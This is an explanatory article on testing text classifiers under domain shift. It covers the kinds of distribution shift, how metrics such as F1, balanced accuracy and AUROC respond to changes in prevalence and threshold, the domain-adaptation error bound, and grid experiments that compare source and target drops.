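# Testing text classifiers in and out of domain under the same metrics and datasets

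## What in-domain and cross-domain tests measure

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, or English or Portuguese. A few classifiers use handwritten rules, but most learn from examples. People label thousands of documents by hand, and a learning algorithm fits a function from text to label. That function may be a simple formula over word counts or a language model with billions of parameters, but both are tested the same way.

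The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which splits the labelled documents into three parts. The algorithm learns from the training set. The researcher uses the validation set to make choices such as how fast the model should learn or which saved version to keep. The researcher uses the test set only at the end, to compute the score reported in the paper.

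Hiding the test set catches a classifier that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned patterns specific to one dataset, because all three parts of the dataset share the same authors, period and annotators. The procedure assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, a survey of methods for adapting language models to new text, state outright that this assumption fails in practice and that performance drops as a result.

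The source domain is the body of text that supplied the training data, and the target domain is a different one where the classifier is tested or used. The in-domain score is performance on held-out examples from the source domain. The cross-domain score, which many papers call the out-of-domain or out-of-distribution (OOD) score, is performance on a domain that contributed nothing to training. Subtracting the cross-domain score from the in-domain score gives the drop in performance, but some of that drop may occur because the target text is harder for any classifier.

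### What counts as a domain

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat et al., 2023) defines a domain as a joint distribution P(X,Y), where X is the text and Y is its correct label. P(X,Y) is the probability that a particular text and label occur together, and two domains differ whenever these probabilities differ. Book reviews and airline reviews are therefore different domains and, strictly speaking, so are last year's book reviews and this year's.

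Ramponi and Plank formally define a domain more narrowly, as only the texts and how often each occurs, P(X). They treat the relation of label to text, P(Y|X), as part of the task, so two datasets that define hate speech differently represent two tasks. The joint definition suits testing better because moving a classifier from one dataset to another changes both P(X) and P(Y|X).

Outside its mathematical definitions, researchers use "domain" loosely to mean topic, genre, style, platform or period, among other things. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls it an overloaded term with no agreed meaning. Ramponi and Plank ask whether Twitter is one domain or many, and point out that the Penn Treebank, which the field has long treated as pure newswire, also contains reviews and some prose.

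People can't reliably sort text into domains by reading it. Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, hired 12 annotators to label about 9,100 sentences from 11 kinds of source, such as fiction, interviews and textbooks. Three annotators labeled each sentence. Their agreement on genre was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for five-sentence passages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three labeled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it came from a work of fiction. With 100 topics to choose from, agreement on topic was 0.42 for sentences and 0.38 for passages. Whole documents would presumably be easier to label, so these figures are a low estimate of what readers can do. Still, they are a good reason to distrust broad domain labels. In most experiments a domain is one dataset, so a result about "news to social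 media" covers only one news dataset and one collection of posts.

### Three things that can change

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The names of the common shifts come from which factor moves.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the correct label for any given text, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) uses the shift from IMDb film reviews to customer reviews as its example for text. Customer reviews may discuss batteries instead of actors, but an enthusiastic sentence is still positive.

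In label shift, the class shares, P(Y), change while the distribution of texts within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. A class's share of a test set is its prevalence, which can be tiny in real use. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets sampled at random from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.7% were hateful, with 1.7% in the Indian sample and 0.2% in the Kenyan one.

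A hypothetical example shows how a change in prevalence affects a classifier. Suppose a slur appears in half of all hateful posts and in 1% of the rest. In a training set where half the posts are hateful, 98% of posts with the slur are hateful. At a prevalence of 0.7%, only 26% are. The definition of hate and the slur's frequency among hateful posts are the same in both cases, but a classifier that learned to treat the slur as near-certain proof of hate will be wrong about roughly three in four of the posts that contain it.

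Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), in which the same text deserves a different label. *Sentiment Analysis* (2013) gives the example "Go read the book", which is praise in a book review and criticism in a film review. Changing the annotators' instructions can have the same effect, even if the language doesn't change.

Papers don't always use these names in the same way. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses all three in the senses above, but *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses "label shift" for a change in P(Y|X), which is called concept shift here. Comparing papers therefore requires checking the formula behind each name.

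Moving between real datasets also mixes the three shifts. Religious hate made up 41% of the hate that Tonneau and colleagues found in the Indian sample and none of it in the Kenyan one, so the hateful class differs in content as well as size. A single cross-domain score combines the effects of all these differences. To learn which shift lowered the score, an experimenter has to vary one at a time, for instance by resampling the target test set until its class shares match the source.

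### Neighbouring problems with similar names

A cross-domain score means little until one knows what the method had seen of the target beforehand. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, a comparison of methods for image classifiers, draw the line this way. In domain generalisation, the learner gets labelled data from one or more training domains and nothing at all from the test domain. In domain adaptation, it also gets unlabelled examples from the test domain. Ramponi and Plank add a supervised variety of adaptation, with a small amount of labelled target data. (They also use "domain generalization" for building one system to serve several targets known in advance, which is a weaker demand.)

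Adaptation may well be the sensible choice for a company with a million unlabelled posts from its own forum. But its score measures how well a method does after using data from the target domain, so it shouldn't be listed in the same column as the score of a method that used none.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a separate problem. A detector checks whether a text resembles the training data and leaves the text's class to the classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that flags a text when the classifier's highest class probability falls below a cut-off. Researchers grade a detector on how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar text, whereas they use a cross-domain test to grade the classifier's labels, however unfamiliar the text is.

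In adversarial testing, an attacker edits a text until the classifier gets it wrong, using changes that wouldn't alter how a human reads it, such as misspelling "place" as "plcae" or replacing a word with a synonym. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, list the usual measures as the share of attacks that succeed and the number of queries they take. These measures describe a search for the worst case against one model. Cross-domain tests instead use existing text from another domain and reuse the in-domain metrics, so in-domain and cross-domain scores can be compared.

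### The metrics, from one table

Take a filter for toxic comments and a test set of 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic. The prevalence of toxic comments is 10%. A confusion matrix sets the filter's decisions against the human labels:

| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 870 |

The common metrics follow by arithmetic.

| Metric | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
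| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | 930/1,000 = 93% |
| Precision | Share of flagged comments that are toxic | 60/90 = 67% |
| Recall, or true positive rate (TPR) | Share of toxic comments that the filter flags | 60/100 = 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless comments that the filter flags | 30/900 = 3.3% |
| F1, toxic class | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.63 |
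| F1, non-toxic class | The same, with the classes swapped | 0.96 |
| Macro-F1 | Unweighted mean of the two F1 values | 0.80 |

Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a company looking for tweets about its pies, which make up 100 of a million tweets. A classifier that rejects every tweet is 99.99% accurate but finds none of them. In the toxicity example, a filter that flags nothing scores 90% on accuracy but 0.47 on macro-F1, because its F1 on the toxic class is zero and that class counts for half of the average. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would, so a filter needs both to be high to get a good F1. However, F1 depends on prevalence, which matters when the test sets have different class shares.

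All of these numbers are calculated at one threshold. Most classifiers give each text a score, and someone picks the threshold above which the system flags it. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on that choice. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and if the toxic comment has the higher score in 82,800 of them, AUROC is 0.92. AUROC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scoring. According to *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), this interpretation is the same at any class balance, which makes AUROC attractive when prevalence varies between domains.

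However, *LxCIM* (2025) notes that rank-based metrics, such as AUROC, do not change when a transformation preserves the order of the scores. If all scores rise on the new domain but keep their order, AUROC stays the same, while the old threshold may flag nearly everything.

The other common choice is TPR at a fixed FPR. TPR at 1% FPR is the share of toxic comments the filter catches when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags only 9 of the 900 harmless comments. If it catches 35 of the 100 toxic ones, the value is 35%. This value can be low even when AUROC is high. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of machine-written text at 1% FPR. For this reason, *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of detector, uses TPR at 1% FPR as its main metric and AUROC as a secondary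 one. That seems right where a false positive means accusing a student of cheating, but a filter that only queues posts for human review can tolerate a higher FPR.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If method A scores 0.74 across domains in one paper and method B scores 0.70 in another, we can conclude almost nothing about which method is better unless seven things match between the two tests.

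- Training data: more labelled text, or more varied text, can raise a score whatever the method.
- Test sets: some targets are harder than others, so an easy one flatters whichever method gets it.
- Label mapping: the rule that turns each dataset's labels into a common set decides which answers count as right.
- Metric: the toxicity filter above gets 93% or 0.63, depending on whether one reports accuracy or F1.
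- Threshold rule: with the same scores, a different cut-off gives different precision, recall and F1.
- Tuning budget: a method that gets 200 tries at its settings has more chances of a lucky one than a method that gets five.
- Access to target data: a method that has seen the target, even unlabelled, has had help.

Matching the training data includes matching its amount. Calderon and colleagues gave each of their six sentiment domains 10,000 training examples, so that any domain could serve as source or target without its size affecting the result. Sharing a test set also lets a researcher compare two methods document by document, which helps distinguish a real difference from luck. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin, classifier A beats B by 70% to 50% on ten documents. When they repeatedly draw ten documents at random from those ten, with repeats allowed, one draw gives a tie and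 another puts B ahead.

How labels are mapped between datasets can affect cross-domain results more than anything else. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) contrasts the Wikipedia-based toxicity datasets, whose target is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments, with a Twitter dataset that separates hate speech from merely offensive language. Testing a classifier from one on the other requires deciding whether "offensive" counts as positive. In the tweets of Tonneau and colleagues, offensive posts outnumber hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese, so counting them as positive would make the positive class 3.5 and 20 times as large, respectively. The datasets often give little help with this decision. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) found that most hate speech datasets define their individual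 labels but don't explicitly document the broader concept they are meant to capture.

Comparing classifiers requires a consistent rule for setting their thresholds, and leaving each at its default does not provide one. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces false positive rates for detectors of AI-written text at a cut-off of 0.5, where Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.00% of human texts and GLTR flagged 99.3%. At that cut-off, the detectors' accuracies mostly reflect how each scales its scores. *Who Writes What* instead sets each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of human texts. *AEyeDE* (2026) chooses thresholds on the validation split and keeps them fixed for the test. Both rules are defensible, but they can rest on different assumptions about the target domain. Setting a threshold to a false positive rate on the target domain requires labelled negatives from that domain, which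 a user new to it may not have.

Tuning raises the same difficulty, because choosing settings requires validation data, which must come from some domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every algorithm 20 random draws of its settings for each test domain, then repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in all. They also argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings without the test domain. In their view, researchers who do use the test domain to choose settings should disclose it and limit how often they consult it. Without a limit, they point out, researchers could train on the test domain, and the score would no longer measure cross-domain performance.

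## Theory: error bounds and the comparability of scores

Learning theory puts a ceiling on how badly a classifier can do on a target domain, given how well it does on its source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known version, for classifiers that choose between two labels. Apart from a term for sampling error, it reads:

target error ≤ source error + ½ · divergence + λ

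Error is the share of texts labelled wrongly, or one minus accuracy. The divergence measures how much the texts of the two domains differ, and it can be estimated without labels. λ (lambda) is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier could achieve, out of all those the learning algorithm could have produced.

Subtracting the source error from both sides of the inequality shows that the source drop, the fall in accuracy from source to target, is at most half the divergence plus λ.

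### Why the bound holds

Whenever the trained classifier h mislabels a target text, either the best joint classifier h* mislabels it too or the two give it different labels. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* label target texts differently.

On source texts, h and h* disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. They may disagree more often on the target, but the increase is at most half the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues define the divergence as twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers available to the algorithm, between a pair's disagreement rates on the source and the target. Adding the terms gives the bound, in which λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

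They call this quantity the HΔH-divergence, where H is the set of available classifiers, which might contain every linear formula over 1,600 word counts. A measure that counts every possible difference between two distributions would also give a valid bound, but nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples, and it would include differences that could not affect any classifier in H.

### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

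A simpler relative, the H-divergence, looks at one classifier at a time instead of at pairs. It is twice the largest difference between the share of source texts and the share of target texts to which a single classifier in H gives the label 1. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can compute it by trying to tell the domains apart:

1. Take equal numbers of unlabelled texts from both domains.
2. Mark each source text 0 and each target text 1.
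3. Find the classifier in H that best predicts these marks, and call its error rate e.
4. The estimated divergence is 2(1 − 2e).

The divergence ranges from 0, when the domains are indistinguishable and e is 0.5, to 2, when the classifier separates them perfectly and e is 0.

The bound is seldom useful as a number. If the domain classifier is right about 80% of texts, the divergence is 1.2. Half of that is 0.6, so the bound allows a target error above 60%, while a coin toss is wrong 50% of the time. With a source error of 10% and a λ of 5%, the bound falls below 50% only if the domain classifier gets at least about a third of the texts wrong. A classifier separating book reviews from kitchenware reviews makes far fewer errors than that.

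Ben-David and colleagues estimated the distance term on Amazon reviews of five kinds of product, with apparel as the target. For books and DVDs as sources, that term alone was well above 0.5. They say their curves are not meant to approximate the true error numerically. The estimate may also be too low, because a trained domain classifier may not be the best one in H. It therefore gives a lower bound on the H-divergence, which is itself a lower bound on the HΔH-divergence. A guarantee requires an upper bound, which is intractable to compute for linear classifiers.

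λ is the worse problem, because measuring it takes labelled target texts. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those to estimate it would have no need to transfer a classifier in the first place. They treat λ as negligible for product reviews, on the reasonable ground that one list of positive and negative words should work for every product.

That assumption fails when datasets define their labels differently. Suppose two teams annotate posts from the same platform and disagree about 20% of them, because one team counts crude insults as hate and the other doesn't. The texts have the same distribution, so the divergence is zero. Yet any classifier must contradict at least one team on each disputed post, so λ is at least 0.2. A domain classifier can't detect this, because it uses the texts but not their hate labels.

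The bound is also one-sided, so a large divergence permits a large drop but doesn't imply one. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, give the example of finding names in newsgroup posts, where the "To:" field identifies the domain almost perfectly but has little to do with the task. They train the domain classifier on the task model's last hidden layer instead of the raw text, in the hope that this layer no longer encodes such irrelevant features. This may well predict the drop better, but it still uses no target labels, so it can't detect a change in what the labels mean.

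Only the qualitative part of the theory holds up. In the Amazon experiments, more distant sources gave higher target error, and the theoretical curves had roughly the same shape as the measured ones. Experiments are needed to determine how closely divergence tracks the drop in performance across many pairs of domains.

The bound also applies only to accuracy. *Domain Adaptation*, which builds on earlier work by Ben-David's group, extends such bounds to other loss functions (ways of penalising wrong predictions). These results don't carry over directly to F1, because F1 isn't an average of penalties over individual texts. Most papers on rare classes report F1, which can fall sharply even when the classifier's error rate on each class stays the same.

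### The same error rates, different scores

Take a classifier that catches 90% of positive texts and wrongly flags 10% of negative ones, in the source and the target alike. Its recall is 0.9 and its FPR is 0.1. Write π for prevalence. Then:

accuracy = π · recall + (1 − π) · (1 − FPR)

precision = π · recall / [π · recall + (1 − π) · FPR]

F1 on the positive class = 2π · recall / [π · recall + (1 − π) · FPR + π]

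Here are the results for a test set of 10,000 texts:

| Prevalence | Positives caught | Negatives flagged | Accuracy | Precision | F1, positive class | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

If the classifier were trained on balanced data and tested on a forum with 10% positives, its F1 would fall by 26 points, even though it would recognise each class exactly as well as before. A reader would naturally mistake this fall for poor generalisation. At the 0.7% prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues found for hateful tweets, the classifier's F1 would be 0.11.

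A change in prevalence can also hide a decline in performance. Suppose the classifier moves from a source with 10% positives to a target with 50%, and its recall falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while its FPR rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The shares of positives it misses and negatives it wrongly flags both triple, but its F1 rises from 0.64 to 0.70.

Whether an F1 score is poor also depends on the prevalence of positives, π. Flagging every text gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.67 at 50% prevalence and 0.18 at 10%. An F1 of 0.64 is therefore worse than flagging everything on a balanced test set, but far better than flagging everything on one with 10% positives.

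Accuracy stays at 0.90 in the table only because the classifier is equally good on both classes. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give an example with a recall of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1. As prevalence falls from 50% to 0.1%, accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.90 while F1 drops from 0.84 to 0.02. They find that 11 of the 22 common metrics they classify change when only prevalence changes, including precision, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which researchers often recommend for imbalanced data.

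The formulas assume pure label shift, where the texts within each class stay the same. In real target domains the error rates change too, so the formulas show how much of a drop in score a change in prevalence could cause by itself.

### Which metrics are invariant to prevalence

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) gives a formal test for whether a metric depends on class prevalence. In a confusion matrix with one column per true class, multiplying a column by a constant makes that class more or less common without changing how the classifier treats it. A metric is prevalence-invariant if its value stays the same under any such multiplication. Of the metrics Opitz examines, only macro recall and two close variants pass. Accuracy, macro precision, macro-F1, weighted F1, Cohen's kappa and MCC fail.

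Macro recall is the unweighted mean of the recall for each class. With two classes it equals balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and 1 − FPR. It is 0.90 in every row of the table above. Its variants replace the ordinary mean with a geometric or harmonic one, which penalises a classifier that neglects one class.

The failure of macro-F1 matters most because researchers often choose it to give every class equal weight. It averages the classes equally, but each class's F1 includes that class's precision, which depends on how common the other classes are. Papers also define macro-F1 differently. Some use the mean of the class F1 scores, as in the table above, and others use the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall. The two scores can differ by as much as 0.5.

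Opitz's remedy is prevalence calibration, which gives every class the same weight by multiplying its column by N / (K × n), where N is the total number of texts, K is the number of classes and n is the size of that class. In the 10% row above, this multiplies the positives by 5 and the negatives by 5/9. The 900 positives caught become 4,500, the 900 negatives flagged become 500, and F1 returns to 0.90. After calibration, accuracy equals macro recall. The score also becomes noisier, since a handful of rare positives may now determine half of it.

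The same reasoning lets a user forecast precision on new data from the recall measured on old data. The forecast is recall times expected prevalence, divided by the share of new texts that the classifier flags. In the 1% row above, that is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.108, or 0.08. No similar formula gives recall from old precision, which is a good reason to publish recall for every class. Opitz warns that the forecast is idealised because it ignores domain shift.

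That warning also applies to macro recall (balanced accuracy), which depends on how hard the negatives are to classify even though it doesn't depend on how many there are. Suppose the harmless comments in the source are all heated arguments, and the classifier flags 10% of them. The target has the same arguments plus nine times as many comments about the weather, none of which the classifier flags. The classifier's FPR falls to 1% and its balanced accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.945, although the classifier itself hasn't changed.

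### A disagreement about macro-F1

In *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP*, Vickers, Monti and colleagues (2024) argue for a metric called Informedness. With two classes, it is recall minus FPR, or equivalently twice the balanced accuracy, minus one, which gives 0.8 in the running example. They interpret it as the proportion of cases in which the classifier makes an informed decision rather than guessing. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the small language model DistilBERT got 57.6% accuracy but an Informedness of 14.7%. Random guessing got 49.9% accuracy and an Informedness of about zero.

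They also describe macro-F1 as robust to prevalence in the two-class case, which seems to contradict Opitz. This is because their simulated classifier gives the right label with a fixed probability and otherwise guesses, choosing each class as often as it occurs in the data. If it gives the right label 80% of the time and the classes are balanced, its recall is 0.9 and its FPR is 0.1. At 10% prevalence it guesses "positive" less often, so its recall falls to 0.82 and its FPR to 0.02. Its F1 scores on the two classes are then 0.82 and 0.98, and their mean is still 0.90.

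So macro-F1 is stable for a classifier that adjusts its guessing to each new class balance. A classifier carried over from another domain cannot adjust, so it keeps its old error rates and scores 0.79. Opitz's result is therefore the relevant one for cross-domain tests. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that Informedness assumes identical class distributions in training and test data.

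### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

Opitz's test doesn't cover AUROC because, as *LxCIM* points out, the test operates on a confusion matrix, while rank-based metrics use the scores themselves. AUROC is by definition independent of prevalence and of any shift that preserves the order of the scores.

Such a shift can still change the error rates at a fixed threshold a lot. Suppose a toxicity filter's scores are normally distributed in each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for harmless comments and 2.56 for toxic ones. A threshold of 1.28 gives a recall of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and AUROC is 0.965. Now suppose the filter is used on a forum where everyone swears, which raises every score by 1. AUROC is still 0.965, but at the old threshold recall is now 0.99 and the FPR is 0.39. If every score had fallen by 1 instead, recall would be 0.61 and the FPR 0.01.

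A threshold can also become wrong when the classifier's scores don't change. Suppose a classifier is trained on balanced data and its probabilities are accurate there. In a domain with 1% positives and otherwise identical classes, a text it scores at 0.5 has a true probability of 1%, and only a score of 0.99 corresponds to a true probability of 50%. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) reports a similar shift in simulations, where the threshold that maximises F1 rose from about 0.55 to about 0.99 as positives became rarer.

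In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text on short news articles unlike the training data. One detector had an AUROC of 0.995, so it ranked nearly every AI-written article above nearly every human one. Yet at the default threshold of 0.5, it caught only 48% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged one of 1,199 human articles. A lower threshold would have caught most of the articles it missed. Another detector, with the same architecture but different training data, flagged 43% of the human articles. Its AUROC was 0.806, which means that poor ranking caused much of its error and no threshold could have made it perform well.

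Threshold and prevalence effects are hard to separate. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, tested a linear fake-news classifier on topics absent from its training data. F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81, while the share of fake articles in the test set fell from 46% to 12%. When Verma resampled the new test set to restore the original share, F1 rose to 0.94. Verma therefore attributes most of the drop to the change in prevalence and a badly placed threshold.

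That conclusion depends on which change one undoes. Verma's figures imply that recall fell from 98.8% to 95.0% and that the FPR rose from 0.6% to 5.5%. Combining each pair of error rates with each prevalence gives four F1 scores:

| | 46% fake | 12% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates on familiar topics | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Error rates on new topics | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The score of 0.97 follows from the formula above, and the other three are Verma's. Lower prevalence alone reduces the score by 2 points and worse error rates alone reduce it by 5, but together they reduce it by 18. The extra false positives reduce the score much more when few articles are fake than when nearly half are, so no single percentage of the drop can be attributed to prevalence.

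The ranking also got worse. Verma found that even the best threshold for the new topics, which requires target labels to find, gives an F1 of 0.89, well below the 0.97 an unchanged classifier would get at the same prevalence.

Verma also attributes a 5.2-point fall in average precision entirely to lost ranking ability, because the metric needs no threshold. But average precision summarises precision across thresholds, and precision depends on prevalence. Baygin and colleagues held the score distributions fixed and cut prevalence from 50% to 1%. AUROC stayed at 0.866, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. Some of the fall Verma reports may therefore also be due to a change in prevalence.

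Papers often recommend average precision, or the closely related area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), over AUROC for rare classes. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* rejects this advice as a general rule and adds that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common.

Unequal treatment of thresholds can also make one method appear better than another when it is not. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), which studies medical tables rather than text, compared a new method with a baseline on a diabetes dataset whose target population had more positives than its source. At a threshold of 0.5, the new method led by 0.089 in F1, with a confidence interval well above zero. The lead disappeared once the baseline could also choose its threshold on source data.

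### Which metric for which question

Since metrics respond to different changes, the choice depends on what the experimenter wants to learn.

| Question | Metric | Changes with prevalence alone? | Uses a fixed threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many decisions are right on this test set? | Accuracy | Usually | Yes |
| How well does the classifier handle each class, whatever its share? | Recall per class, or balanced accuracy | No | Yes |
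| How useful are its flags at this prevalence? | Precision and F1 | Yes | Yes |
| Does it still rank positives above negatives? | AUROC | No | No |
| How much does it catch within a limit on false alarms? | TPR at a fixed FPR | No | No, each test set gets its own |
| Are its probabilities accurate? | Brier score or log loss | Yes | No |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) argues for these two scores because they reward good forecasts over a range of thresholds and prevalences. Its review of papers at three machine-learning venues found that most evaluations used a fixed threshold or only the top-ranked cases.

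AUROC can't replace these scores. Baygin and colleagues built three versions of one classifier with the same accuracy and the same AUROC of 0.825, but two gave badly miscalibrated probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) adds that AUROC doesn't account for one kind of error being more harmful than the other. AUROC also averages over false positive rates that no one would accept in practice, and *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) accordingly finds TPR at 1% FPR more informative on held-out domains.

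In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for using a single number, balanced accuracy, to choose a judge, which is a classifier that labels the outputs of language models so that researchers can compare how often each model misbehaves. On average, the difference a judge measures between two models' rates of misbehaviour is the true difference multiplied by (recall − FPR). Balanced accuracy rises with recall − FPR, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves differences best. Reporting recall and FPR separately, they say, leaves it unclear which judge to choose when one has higher recall and the other has a lower FPR.

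Collot and colleagues' argument is sound for comparing models, but it doesn't transfer to other uses. In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 outputs are violations. Judge A catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B catches 47 and raises 69. A has the higher balanced accuracy, but B has the higher accuracy, F1 and macro-F1. They call B the wrong choice. In a filter that deletes posts, however, A would catch 16 more violations but delete 64 more harmless posts, so B may well be better. The ambiguity that Collot and colleagues want to avoid is a real trade-off between missed violations and false alarms, and a single score settles it without showing how.

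The choice of metric also changes published rankings. Opitz re-scored a 2017 competition to classify tweets by sentiment, which had used macro recall and declared two joint winners. The system in fifth place had the highest accuracy. Its recall ranged only from 64% to 70% across the three classes, compared with 51% to 88% for one of the winners. Opitz also read 42 overview papers from recent competitions in the same series and found that 74% gave no reason for their metric or only a stock phrase. He recommends reporting more than one metric, for example accuracy with macro recall.

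AUROC and a result at a threshold chosen on source data are probably the more informative pair for comparing in-domain with cross-domain performance. If only the thresholded result falls, the classifier can still tell the classes apart, and a new threshold may restore its performance. If AUROC falls too, the classifier's ranking of examples has deteriorated, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

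It is best to report the thresholded result as recall and FPR, with the prevalence of each test set. Readers can then use the formulas above with their own expected prevalence to calculate the precision and F1 they would see if those error rates held. They can't do this from macro-F1 alone, because many combinations of recall and FPR give the same value.

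## Experiments that train and test on every pair of domains

A classifier may score 90 on the domain it was trained on and 75 on another partly because the second domain is harder for any classifier. To measure how much of the drop comes from this difficulty, an experimenter also needs the same method's score when trained and tested on the second domain.

In a full grid, each domain serves as both source and target. With six domains, the experimenter trains one classifier on each and tests it on held-out text from all six, which gives 36 scores. Six are in-domain scores, and the other 30 are cross-domain scores, one for each ordered pair. The order matters because training on book reviews and testing on kitchenware reviews is a different test from the reverse. The experimenter uses the same amount of training data from every domain and the same metric for every test.

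### Two drops from three scores

Calderon and colleagues label the scores by source and target. SS is the source in-domain score, TT is the target in-domain score, and ST is the cross-domain score of a classifier trained on the source and tested on the target. They define two drops:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

Adding and subtracting TT in the first line gives the relation between them:

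source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

The term in brackets compares two in-domain scores, so it involves no transfer. It measures how much harder the target is than the source for this method.

In one example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and a model trained on C scores 70 on C.

| Shift | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop | SS − TT |
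|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | 20 |

The source drop is the same for B and C, but only on B does the model score lower than a classifier trained on the target domain. It trails that classifier by 5 points, and the other 10 points of the drop come from B being harder than A. On C, the model beats the classifier trained on C, which scores 70. Collecting training labels for C would therefore be a waste of money unless they were better or more numerous than the ones used to train that classifier.

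The target drop is also much less affected by prevalence, because TT and ST come from the same test set. In the earlier example, the classifier's F1 fell 26 points when it moved from balanced text to a forum with 10% positives, although its error rates hadn't changed. A classifier trained on the forum with those same error rates would get the same F1 there, so the target drop would be zero. In practice, training on the forum would probably make a classifier flag fewer texts, because positives are rare there, so a badly placed threshold can still produce a target drop.

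The source drop and the target drop have the same average over a complete grid. For the shift from S to T, the source drop equals the target drop plus SS − TT. For the reverse shift, it equals the target drop plus TT − SS, so the differences cancel in the average. The choice of reference can still greatly change the drop for any one shift, including the worst.

### Four combinations of signs

Since either drop can be positive or not, there are four scenarios.

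| Source drop | Target drop | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The classifier does worse than at home and worse than one trained on the target |
| Positive | Zero or negative | The target is harder, and training on it would not have helped |
| Zero or negative | Positive | The target is easier, which hides the cost of training elsewhere |
| Zero or negative | Zero or negative | There is no loss by either measure |

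The shift from A to B belongs in the first row and the shift from A to C in the second. If a model scores 70 in its training domain and 80 on a target domain, and a model trained on that target scores 78 there, the first model belongs in the last row.

The third scenario, which Calderon and colleagues call "unobserved", is the most likely to mislead because scores don't noticeably fall in the new domain. For example, *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) trained several detectors of AI-written text on each of two datasets, PAN CLEF and COLING, and tested them on both. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had an F1 of 96.94 on PAN CLEF after training there but only 67.23 on COLING. Classifiers trained on COLING scored between 78.05 and 82.84 on PAN CLEF, about the same as on COLING itself but well below the 96.94 that XGBoost reached after training on PAN CLEF.

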